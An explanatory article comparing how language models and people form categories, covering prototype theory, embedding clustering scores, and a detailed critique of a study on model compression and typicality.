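# How the categories AI models learn differ from human categories, and what follows for trading and military decisions

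## Categories in people and in language models

People and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next word) sometimes group the same words differently. When asked whether *rat* or *meow* is closer in meaning to *cat*, most people choose *meow*. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 models that had been through only their basic training, and in all 17 the numbers that represent *cat* were closer to those for *rat*. *Rat* is a reasonable answer too, and a zoologist might well choose it. Similarly, people paired *dryer* with *lint*, while the models paired it with *dishwasher*. In these examples people seem to group words by association and the models by type, but Linhardt and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility, because they had picked out the clearest disagreements. On most of their 2,539 word triplets,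 the models' groupings matched those of the human majority.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch wrote in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that to categorise a thing is to treat it, for some purpose, as equivalent to the other members of the category and different from things outside it. Categories matter because people base their expectations on them. An investor who classes a company as an energy company will expect its shares to move with those of other energy companies, and a military analyst who classes a truck as a civilian vehicle will not expect it to carry a launcher. If a model does the classifying and draws the category's boundary differently from the person who relies on it, that person will reason about the wrong set of things and may not notice.

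### How people categorise

In the oldest account, the classical view, a definition determines what belongs to a category. For example, a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. All figures that meet this definition, and only those, are triangles, and they all belong to the category equally.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the classical view that all members of an everyday category share something that other things lack. They took twenty items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. In four of the categories, exactly one attribute held for all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Even the single shared attributes were mostly useless as definitions because they also applied to things outside the category, as "you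 eat it" applies to bread as well as fruit.

The items did overlap, in a pattern Rosch and Mervis called family resemblance after an idea of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. One item shares an attribute with a second, and the second shares a different attribute with a third, but no attribute has to be common to all of them. To measure this, Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the weights for each item. The items with high totals were the ones other people had rated as the best examples. For furniture, people rated chair and sofa highest and telephone lowest. The best examples are the category's prototype, and an item's typicality is how good an example people judge it to be. In ordinary categories this is only a correlation, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings in which they could control the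 overlap. Strings that shared more with their own group, and less with the rival group, were easier to learn and seemed more typical.

People classify typical members of a category faster and learn them earlier, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*. They can also be unsure whether less typical items belong to the category at all. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students to make yes-or-no decisions about 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in each of two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about whether bookends are furniture, and quite often contradicted their own earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundary.

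Judgments of typicality and membership sometimes conflict, mainly for living things. People rate bats as moderately typical birds, but hardly anyone says that a bat is a bird. The same goes for dolphins and fish. So a system that has learned only how bird-like things are would misclassify bats.

Psychologists disagree about what people store in memory to judge whether something belongs to a category. According to prototype theory, people store a summary of the category, and a new item belongs if it matches the summary well enough. According to exemplar theory, they remember individual cases and compare the new item with those, so a strange food can count as fruit because it resembles one particular fruit. Both theories rely on similarity. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* contrasts them with views on which people categorise by something more like a rule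 or a theory about the thing. Bats give these views some support, because people class them as mammals even though they resemble birds.

Categories also nest (collie within dog, dog within animal), and one level, which psychologists call the basic level, seems to be special. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, summarise the main evidence: people can list very few attributes for *vehicle* or *tool*, far more for *car* or *hammer*, and only a handful extra for *two-door car*. Rosch reports the same pattern for the movements people make with objects and for the objects' outlines. Her explanation is that attributes in the world occur in clusters (animals with wings are more likely to have feathers than fur) and that these clusters are most distinct at the basic level.

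Some categories are not based on these bundles. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) examines sets that people put together to reach a goal, such as things to take from a burning house: children, the dog, the stereo, a blanket. These have almost nothing in common apart from being worth saving. Yet people find some members better examples than others, and the differences are as marked as they are for fruit or furniture. Such categories are not well established in memory, although Barsalou suggests that frequent use may change this. Much professional sorting is probably of this kind. For example, general similarity between companies would not produce the category "shares to sell before an interest-rate rise".

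### How far people agree with each other

People categorize things differently, so there is no single human answer to compare a model with. Rosch stated that her principles describe the categories of a culture at a particular time, as its language encodes them. Categories also depend on what people know. Rosch had expected oak and maple to be basic-level categories, but for her students the basic level was tree, which she attributed to their not knowing much about trees. People in the same culture can also see a category differently. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2015) describes an analysis in which one group of people counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time and hiking only 40% of the time, while a second group did the reverse.

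However, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that the structure of people's concepts is largely the same across cultures, languages and three methods of measurement. The two findings are probably compatible, since averages over many people can be stable even when individuals differ from them.

Hampton and Passanisi report figures for that scatter from earlier work by Barsalou. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A group's average typicality ratings are very reliable, above .90. One person's ratings on two occasions correlate at around .8, while those of two different people correlate at only .3 to .6.

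It is therefore sensible to judge a model against how well people agree with each other, and the result depends heavily on whether the comparison is with one person or with an average. Researchers usually use the average, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. If every two people correlate at *r*, one person's correlation with the average of a large crowd is about the square root of *r*. Correlations of .3 to .6 between individuals therefore become roughly .55 to .77 against the average. A model that scores .6 on averaged ratings matches them about as well as a person picked at random would, even though .6 is far below 1.

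In the triplet task, Linhardt and colleagues had at least 17 human judgments for each triplet, and the average rater agreed with the majority 82% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because each rater's own judgment counts toward the majority. Still, a model that reaches 82% agrees with the majority as often as the average rater does.

### How a word becomes a point, and points become groups

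A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that gives the token's position in a space with one dimension for each number. At this stage the embedding is static, so *bat* has the same numbers in a text about caves as in one about baseball.

The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers based on other words in the text (in most current models, only the earlier ones), so after some layers "bat" has different numbers in "inside the cave hung a bat" than in "he swung the bat". Researchers call these adjusted lists contextual embeddings. Each layer produces its own, and their agreement with people varies. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement rose almost steadily through the first two thirds of one small model,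 OpenELM-1.1B, and peaked twice in another, Gemma 2-2B.

To get a single embedding for a word, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, put it into a neutral sentence, "This is a ___.", and read off the numbers at the word's own position. If the word takes up several tokens, they average them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, use the same recipe, which for a word of *n* tokens at a given layer is

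x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and then compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, such as (2, 1) and (4, 2), and 0 for two at right angles, such as (2, 1) and (−1, 2).

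Training tends to give words with similar uses similar embeddings. To sort the words into groups, a researcher then applies a clustering rule to the embeddings. The most common rule, k-means, starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. The researcher chooses *k*, the number of groups. Shani and colleagues, who test models on the old typicality data of Rosch and others, set it to the number of human categories.

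The model itself contains no list of categories. K-means clustering set to find eight groups will return eight, whether or not the points form eight clumps. Treating clusters as categories also assumes one side of the psychologists' dispute, because a cluster is by definition a category based on similarity. A model could in principle have learned that bats are mammals even if its point for a bat lies among its points for birds.

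### Boundaries, internal order and properties

A model can draw the boundary of a category in a different place from people, for example by grouping penguins with fish. It can also form the same groups as people but differ on which members are most typical, with the eagle rather than the robin as the most typical bird. Or it can match people in both respects and still compare items by different properties.

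Two learners can sort the same examples identically while using different rules, so the difference is easy to miss. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, gives the example of a learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule might be bird versus fish, pink versus grey, or flies versus swims, and all three fit. Only a new case can show which rule a learner is using. Given a penguin, a learner using bird versus fish puts it with the flamingo, while one using flies versus swims puts it with the tuna. Wang was commenting on an experiment in which monkeys extended rules such as animate versus inanimate to new pictures but failed on rules that human culture defines.

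An example with six animals shows how the standard scores work. People sort robin, eagle, penguin, trout, tuna and shark into three birds and three fish. A hypothetical model sorts them into fliers (robin, eagle) and swimmers (the other four).

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) starts from how much you learn about the human groups by knowing the model's groups. Before you know anything about an animal, it is equally likely to be a bird or a fish, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model groups it with the fliers, it must be a bird, and no uncertainty remains. If the model groups it with the swimmers, it has a one in four chance of being a bird, and 0.81 bits remain. Four of the six animals are swimmers, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.54 bits, and knowing the model's grouping removes the other 0.46.

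Some of that could be luck. There are 15 ways to choose two animals out of six for the smaller group. Six of them happen to pick two birds or two fish, and those also yield 0.46 bits; the other nine yield nothing. Luck alone therefore gives 0.18 on average. AMI subtracts this from the score and from the highest score available, which is usually the average uncertainty in the two groupings (here 0.96):

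AMI = (0.46 − 0.18) / (0.96 − 0.18) ≈ 0.36

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only as much as chance would predict. In a set this small, misplacing one penguin lowers the score by nearly two thirds, so an AMI of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the items are in the wrong place.

Rank correlation deals with order inside a category. Say people rank the birds robin, eagle, penguin and the model ranks them eagle, robin, penguin. Spearman's formula takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each item:

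ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

With three items, ρ can take only four values, so a serious test needs much longer lists. AMI and ρ are also independent, so a model could recover every human group exactly and still rank the members of each group in the reverse of the human order.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares every pair of items instead of comparing groups. Six animals make 15 pairs. In the simplest version, a pair gets a 1 if its members share a group and a 0 if they don't. The human table has six 1s and the model's has seven. Four pairs get a 1 in both tables, and the correlation between the tables is 0.33. The five pairs that differ all involve the penguin. Real studies use graded similarities instead of 1s and 0s, which is the method's main advantage. If a model puts the penguin slightly too close to the fish, its score falls only a little,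 whereas clustering might group the penguin with the fish and count that as a full error. But RSA cannot show where the boundaries between categories are.

Two systems can agree on every item in a test for different reasons, so none of these scores specifically measures a difference in properties. People can also agree for different reasons. Hampton and Passanisi asked students how typical items were of a category and how important features were to it. For each task, they built a table of how similar the students' answers were to one another, then correlated the two tables, much as in RSA. Across five samples, the tables did not match. Students who agreed about which sports are typical were no more likely than others to agree about what makes something a sport.

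### What a model represents, what it answers and what it uses

A model's written answers can differ considerably from what its embeddings represent, especially in small models. Linhardt and colleagues measured both on the triplet task, using models further trained to follow instructions. Embeddings from the best layer of Qwen-2.5-0.5B agreed with the human majority on 80% of triplets, but the model's written answers agreed on only 44%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which is about fourteen times larger, both figures were 79%. The small model seems to contain information about similarity that it can't express in its answers.

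The results for typicality are similarly split. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which static embeddings accounted poorly for human typicality ratings, while ChatGPT, when asked to rate typicality itself, reached .60 to .64. If those figures are correlations with averaged human ratings, ChatGPT agreed with the average about as closely as an ordinary person would.

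The category structure implied by a model's answers depends partly on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* found that each task on its own gave a fairly human-like structure for the models of the time, but that structures from different tasks matched less well for the same model than they did for people. Agreement among models can also mislead. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one example of each of many categories. For the 20 categories that also had human data, 92% of the models' answers matched an answer that some person had given. But the most popular answer received on average 69% of the models' votes, so asking a second model provides little independent confirmation.

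Shani and colleagues could not include GPT-5 or Claude because their method needs the models' embeddings, which the companies don't release. Most evidence about what happens inside models therefore comes from open models, which are often small, while evidence about the strongest models comes mostly from their answers.

People who rely on a model's decisions need to know which distinctions it uses to make them. A model may represent the difference between two kinds of company, and explain it well when asked, but sort the day's news by something else. To find out, researchers have to intervene by switching parts of the model's internal state on or off and checking whether the output changes. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 2B with the biological class, order and family of 26 animals. The parts that affected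 the model's answer about an animal's class were generally a subset of those that affected its answer about the order, which were generally a subset of those that affected its answer about the family. Using the overlap between the parts for different species, the researchers rebuilt a family tree of the animals that was very accurate for classes but had notable mistakes at lower levels. However, Gemma 2 2B could not do the task reliably even without interventions, so the interventions steered its answers poorly, and the researchers moved the experiment to an appendix.

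## Clustering a model's word representations against human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., ICLR 2026) compares embeddings from more than 40 open models with category data that Rosch and others collected in the 1970s. It concludes that models broadly match people on category boundaries, match them much less on which members are typical, and compress information more efficiently than people do. The conclusions about boundaries and typicality mostly hold up, although the headline figures probably overstate the match on boundaries. The conclusion about efficiency seems to follow from the choice of measure, and would probably have been the same whatever the models had learned.

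### The words and the models

Shani and colleagues digitised three data sets: Rosch's 48 items in eight categories (1973), Rosch's 552 items in ten categories (1975), and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 449 items in 18 categories. Together these contain 1,049 items and, by Shani and colleagues' count, 34 categories. Each item has a category and a typicality score.

Most of the models have between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The majority are decoders, including models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. Decoders, the type of model behind today's chatbots, predict the next word from the words before it. A few are encoders, such as BERT, Google's 2018 model. An encoder reads the words on both sides of a position, and BERT learned by filling in blanks. Shani and colleagues also included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older programs that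 give each word one fixed embedding, and the text half of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions.

For each data set, they ran k-means from a hundred random starting positions and averaged the results. They did this for the static embeddings and for the contextual embeddings at every layer, and reported the layer whose clusters best matched the human categories. Choosing the best layer afterwards slightly overstates how well the models agree with people, since the highest of several dozen noisy scores is partly luck.

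Shani and colleagues used static embeddings because the people in the original studies also saw the words without any surrounding text. But someone who is asked how good an example of a fruit an orange is knows that *orange* means the fruit, whereas the static embedding blends the fruit with the colour. Shani and colleagues say that words with several meanings are very rare in their data and can't explain the results. However, their count from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words, gives a median of two senses per word and a mean of about 3.5. WordNet divides senses finely, so many of these are probably harmless, but ambiguity could still account for some of the mismatch.

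### How well the groups match

Across models and data sets, the AMI between the models' clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Every model did better than random clustering.

The static figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed table, where static AMI scores range from about 0 to 0.29. BERT-large scores 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 on the three data sets, and Llama 3.1 70B never scores above 0.04. The table also contains negative values for normalised mutual information, a related score that can't be negative, so either the researchers subtracted a baseline from it or the table has an error.

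Bolik and colleagues measured the scores again on the same words, as a baseline for a study of models' internal features. They used eight models and k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which the centre of each group is one of the items. Static scores were between 0.06 and 0.12, close to the low figures in the table, and best-layer scores were between 0.30 and 0.49. So static embeddings from modern models probably hold only a little of the human category structure, and most of it appears after the word has passed through some layers. This matters to anyone who plans to group words or company names by their raw embeddings.

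It is also unclear how high a person would score. Psychologists who study typicality deliberately include poor examples of a category, and some of these are hardly members at all. The data sets list *bat* under birds and *bandaid* under clothing, so a model that separates bats from birds loses points for a judgment nearly everyone would share. People also differ in what they mean by ordinary words. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* estimates that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct variants of meaning across the population. One person's sorting of the 1,049 items would therefore also fall short of a perfect score of 1. Without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether an AMI of 0.55 is well below human agreement or fairly close to it.

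The ratings are also about fifty years old and come from Americans, while the models learned from recent text by writers in many places. Some objects have changed since then. The telephone was already rated a poor example of furniture in the 1970s, and it would probably be rated even lower today, when most people carry one in a pocket. A disagreement over such a word is better explained by the age of the ratings than by the model.

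### Typicality inside the categories

To test whether the model's representations reflect human judgments of typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as *robin* and *bird*, and correlated it with the human ratings. If the representations matched those judgments, typical birds would be closer to *bird* than penguins are.

This was barely true of most models. The table gives the correlations for some of them. The three numbers in each cell are for Rosch's 1973 data, Rosch's 1975 data, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's data.

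| Model | Type | Static embeddings | Layer that best separates categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | encoder | 0.38 / 0.28 / 0.25 | −0.12 / 0.15 / 0.03 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.01 / 0.04 / −0.03 | −0.01 / 0.04 / −0.02 |
| CLIP text (ViT-B/32) | encoder, learned with pictures | 0.53 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.06 / 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | decoder | 0.28 / 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.11 / 0.10 |
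| Llama 3 70B | decoder | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.16 | −0.11 / 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | decoder | 0.00 / 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.10 / 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Phi-2 | decoder | −0.06 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.33 / 0.14 / −0.03 |
| Word2Vec | fixed embeddings | 0.44 / 0.35 / 0.44 | none |

Almost every model falls far below the .55 to .77 expected of a person picked at random. CLIP comes close on the 1973 data, but that set has only 48 words, few enough for chance alone to produce correlations of nearly 0.3. On the two larger data sets, Word2Vec, which learned from text alone, does better than CLIP. CLIP's training on pictures may therefore not explain its result on the 1973 data, even though how typical a bird seems may depend partly on what it looks like.

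Part of the weakness may come from the way the correlations were pooled. The significance marks in the paper fit a single correlation over all the items in a data set, rather than one for each category. If so, the similarity of *robin* to *bird* competes in one ranking with the similarity of *chair* to *furniture*, and the result depends partly on the category names. Suppose there are two categories of three items each. People rank the six items alternately, so that one category has ranks 1, 3 and 5 and the other has 2, 4 and 6. A model puts each category in exactly the human order, but all the items in the first category are closer to their category's name than any in the second, which gives them ranks 4, 5 and 6 against 1, 2 and 3. Then

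ρ = 1 − 6 × (9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9) / (6 × 35) = 0.2

so a model that had typicality entirely right would score about the same as the better decoders do.

Bolik and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a separate correlation for each category. In all eight models, the correlations for most categories were still weak and scattered around zero. So pooling can't be the main reason for the poor results, at least for the decoders they tested.

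A more serious doubt is whether similarity to the category's name measures typicality at all. The word *bird* also appears in idioms and in sentences where nobody would name a species, and these uses affect its embedding. If prototype theory is right, the average of the members' embeddings might be a better point of comparison than the label's embedding. The earlier ChatGPT results also showed that a model can give fairly human typicality ratings when asked. The low correlations show that this particular distance doesn't capture human typicality, but the model may still contain that information.

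Shani and colleagues also report that the layers that are best at separating categories are the worst at preserving typicality. They suggest choosing a layer according to whether the user needs broad groups or fine distinctions within a group. The drop in correlation with typicality is clear for BERT and CLIP, and large for Llama 3 70B, but the evidence for the other decoders is mixed. On Rosch's 1975 data, the largest set, 24 decoders have both a static and a best-layer figure, and the correlation fell in 11 of them and rose in 13. Most of these were small changes to correlations that were already close to zero. The advice about layers may be sound for encoders, but a company that uses a decoder would have to test it on its own data.

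### Encoders and decoders

Small encoders match human categories better than much larger decoders. The largest Llama and Qwen models in the study have about 200 times as many parameters as BERT-large, an encoder. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which have no layers to choose from, reached AMI scores similar to those of modern decoders at their best layers. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding and generating language rely on different mechanisms.

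Encoders and decoders usually learn from different text, which could produce the gap without any difference in mechanism. The researchers compared four model families whose training data they could match (GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5), and encoders kept their advantage. But only T5 has an encoder, and it also has a decoder, so the check depends heavily on one family. It makes training data a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

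The way decoders process text may also put them at a disadvantage in this test. When a word consists of several tokens, a decoder computes the numbers for the first token without using the later ones, and those numbers are still included in the word's average. An encoder uses the whole word to compute the numbers for every token. However, Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the number of tokens and AMI, which suggests that the effect is small.

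An encoder architecture is not enough to produce human-like typicality. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained on more text with a different recipe, and its correlations with typicality are about zero. BERT's correlation of 0.38 must therefore come at least partly from its training or vocabulary.

Making decoders larger doesn't seem to be enough to bring their embedding clusters closer to human categories either. Bolik and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3, and the best-layer AMI was 0.47 at 270 million parameters, 0.49 at 1 billion, 0.44 at both 4 and 12 billion, and 0.40 at 27 billion. It would be risky to extend this trend to the strongest closed models, which are probably much larger and have had far more training after pretraining.

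### A formula for compression

The claim about efficiency rests on ideas from information theory. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, deals with descriptions that leave something out. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, give the example of MP3 files, which save space by discarding frequencies that people typically can't hear. The *rate* is the number of bits the description keeps, and the *distortion* is the error that results from what it drops. A good description makes a weighted sum of the two small:

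R + λD

where λ sets how much an error costs compared with a bit.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, makes the choice of what to keep more precise. It names a variable *Y* that the description should help to predict. If *X* is the original item and *C* is its compressed version, such as the category it belongs to, the best *C* minimises

I(X; C) − β I(C; Y)

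*I* is mutual information in bits, the quantity that AMI corrects for chance. The first term penalizes keeping details about the item, and the second rewards keeping details that bear on *Y*. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

Shani and colleagues keep the first term and replace the second. Their measure, which they call L, is

L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

with β set to 1 for the main results. They call the first term complexity. Suppose someone picks one of |X| items at random. Identifying it takes log₂|X| bits. Once you know that it belongs to a group *c* with |c| members, only log₂|c| bits of uncertainty remain. Averaging this over the items and subtracting gives the information that the group supplied:

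I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |c| log₂|c|

Complexity therefore depends only on the sizes of the groups. It would be the same if all the words within them were shuffled.

The distortion term is where the meaning of the words comes in. It is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group:

distortion = (1/|X|) Σ_c Σ_{x in c} |x − centre of c|²

A low L means there are few groups, or very uneven ones, and that the items in each group still lie close together. The formula has no outside variable *Y*, so how much meaning a grouping loses depends entirely on distances in the model's own space.

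On this measure, the models' k-means clusters scored lower (better) than the human categories for most numbers of clusters. Static embeddings had the lowest scores. The human categories were also looser than the models' clusters on a second measure, which estimates how varied the embeddings in a group are. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they need them for reasoning, communication and unfamiliar situations. They add that people are less efficient only by these measures.

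### Five animals on a line

A small example shows which groupings score well on L. Suppose a model represents words in one dimension, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4, salmon at 5 and trout at 6. People would sort the animals into three birds and two fish, but k-means, set to find two groups, puts the penguin with the fish.

Both groupings have one group of three and one of two, so their complexity is the same:

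log₂ 5 − (3 log₂ 3 + 2 log₂ 2) / 5 = 2.32 − 1.35 = 0.97 bits

The distortion is very different. The centre of the three birds is at 1.67, and their squared distances from it add up to 8.67. The two fish add 0.5. Dividing by five gives

(8.67 + 0.5) / 5 = 1.83

for the human grouping. In the k-means grouping, robin and sparrow contribute 0.5, and penguin, salmon and trout contribute 2:

(0.5 + 2) / 5 = 0.50

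So L is 2.80 for the human categories and 1.47 for the model's clusters. The model has only classed a penguin as a fish, but by the paper's reasoning it has found a balance between compression and meaning that is closer to optimal.

K-means was bound to score better here because it reduces the squared distances between items and the centres of their groups, which are what the distortion term adds up. If it started from the human grouping, with centres at 1.67 and 5.5, it would move the penguin at the next step because the penguin is closer to the fish. Nobody designed the human categories to be compact in the model's space, so they will nearly always score worse there. Exceptions are possible because k-means sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution and because groups of different sizes have different complexity. With hundreds of words and many dimensions, however, human categories are very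 unlikely to score better.

Measuring distortion in people's similarity space instead of the model's can reverse the result. Suppose people place the penguin at 2, close to the other birds, and the other animals stay where they are. The human grouping then has a distortion of 0.50, and the grouping that puts the penguin with the fish has 1.83. The same argument would show that people compress more efficiently than models. Shani and colleagues measured both groupings in the models' spaces, so their comparison shows only that human categories differ from the models' clusters, which the AMI scores had already shown.

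The appendices don't answer this objection. One calculates L for two extreme cases. With every item in its own group, distortion is zero and L is log₂|X|, or 2.32 for the five animals. With all of them in one group, complexity is zero and L is the total variance, which is 5.36 here. By this measure, having no categories at all (2.32) is better than distinguishing birds from fish (2.80). That ranking also depends on the scale of the space. If every distance were half as long, distortion would fall to a quarter of its value, and L for the bird-and-fish grouping would be only 1.43. Comparing L between models is therefore unsafe unless their embeddings have first been brought to a common scale.

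In another appendix, varying β shifts the balance between distortion and complexity more in decoders than in encoders. This result is useful for comparing models with each other, but not for comparing them with people. In the example, the k-means grouping scores better for every positive value of β, because the groupings are equally complex and its distortion is lower.

### Compression for a purpose

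The original information bottleneck avoids the problem by measuring how much information the categories keep about a chosen variable, *Y*. If *Y* is whether an animal can fly, the k-means grouping keeps all 0.97 bits, because the robin and sparrow are the only two of the five animals that can. The human grouping keeps only 0.42. If *Y* is whether the animal has feathers, the human grouping keeps 0.97 bits and the k-means grouping keeps 0.42, so neither is more efficient in general. Similarly, an analyst's grouping of companies could look untidy in a model's space and still be better for predicting how their shares will respond to a rise in interest rates.

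Human categories can look very efficient when researchers specify what a category should convey. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky describe human colour-naming systems as close to the optimum of the standard information bottleneck, at many levels of detail. Colour is an unusually tidy domain, so this may not carry over to furniture or vegetables, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that human categories are inefficient by nature.

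The other results in *From Tokens to Thoughts* don't fit a simple trade-off between compression and human meaning either. Among models with matched training data, encoders had lower L than decoders and also agreed better with human categories. Static embeddings had the lowest L but, according to the detailed table and repeat measurements, agreed with people rather poorly. Shani and colleagues also found that Spanish, German, Italian and Russian words were more compressed than English ones, especially in small models, which they attribute to a lack of training text in those languages. If they are right, a low L is little evidence that a model has learned well.

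L also doesn't seem to predict how capable a model is. Shani and colleagues compared it with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 13 models trained to follow instructions. The correlation was −0.20, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.51). But with only 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The best and worst MMLU scores, 72% and 37%, belong to two Gemma models with almost the same L (2.47 and 2.38). Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters both have an L of about 1.3. L apparently depends more on a model's family than on its ability, as one would expect if it partly reflected the scale of each family's embeddings.

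Conklin and colleagues did find a relationship between compression and performance, using a measure that has an outside target. For them *X* is the text a model has read, *Y* is the text that follows, and *Z* is the model's representation. They approximated the texts by single tokens or short runs of tokens, estimated how much information *Z* holds about each, and took the ratio:

optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

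The ratio is high when most of what the model retains about the past is useful for predicting what comes next. Across 47 open models, it correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the following text barely correlated with performance by itself (0.08), while models that retained less about their input tended to do somewhat better (−0.38). Conklin and colleagues studied ordinary web text and did not look at categories, so their result does not show whether human-like categories make a model more capable. It does suggest that compression can be useful to measure, as long as the measure includes how much the retained information helps prediction.

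## Giving models the similarity and rating tasks used with people

Psychologists cannot inspect a person's concepts directly, so they infer how people organise them from answers to simple questions about words and pictures. Researchers can ask language models the same questions, even when a company keeps its model's embeddings private. On these tasks, models form mostly the same broad groups as people and rate many properties of words much as people do. Their ratings match people's less closely for colour, sound and bodily movement, and how closely a model's answers match people's can also depend on the task and its wording.

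### How the odd-one-out task works

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a strawberry, a lemon and a fire engine, most people would presumably pick the fire engine, which makes the strawberry and the lemon the most similar pair. Someone who notices colour first might pick the lemon. The third object gives the context for the comparison, so participants don't have to define similarity or put a number on it.

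The usual set of objects is THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs. The objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, too many to test them all. The psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues gathered 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people online, equal to about 0.44% of the possible triplets.

To find the properties behind these choices, a program called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) gives each object a list of numbers, at first random, and adjusts them until they predict the choices well. Each number stands for how much of some property the object has, but nobody tells the program what the properties are. To predict a choice among objects *i*, *j* and *k*, it multiplies the lists for each pair number by number, adds the products, and compares the results:

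P(k is the odd one out) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

If the properties are food, redness and vehicle, the strawberry might score (1.5, 1, 0), the lemon (1.5, 0, 0) and the fire engine (0, 1, 1.5). The products add up to 2.25 for strawberry and lemon, 1 for strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for lemon and fire engine. The formula then gives the fire engine a 72% chance of being the odd one out and the lemon a 21% chance. Without redness, the lemon's chance would fall to 9%. One choice is almost no evidence of whether a person uses colour, but a difference of this size is easy to detect over millions of choices.

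SPoSE doesn't allow negative numbers and penalises large totals, so most of the numbers shrink to nearly zero and each object is left with a handful of properties. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. If they are all red, the name is obvious, but some dimensions mix several properties, so the label is partly subjective.

### Which dimensions matched

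Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same 4.7 million triplets of objects to two models. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names with short descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. They kept 66 dimensions for each model because the human data had produced 66 and further ones added little, so the equal numbers are not a finding.

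The dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets and 63.4% of Gemini's, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Neither model is perfectly consistent, so even an ideal set of dimensions could predict only about 65% of GPT-3.5's choices and 74% of Gemini's. For people, the dimensions predicted 64.1% of choices out of a possible 67%. Both models' choices clearly follow some stable structure, but the dimensions account for people's choices more completely.

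That structure overlaps with the human one. Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in people and in both models. With 1,854 objects, a correlation of 0.4 is very unlikely to be luck, but it is a loose standard for a match. Two dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance and could rank many objects quite differently.

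The models lacked people's dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and grids. They had some narrower dimensions that people lacked, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks. Du and colleagues suggest that people fold such groups into broader ones like food. The models divide these categories more finely, but they may still agree with people about what counts as a vegetable.

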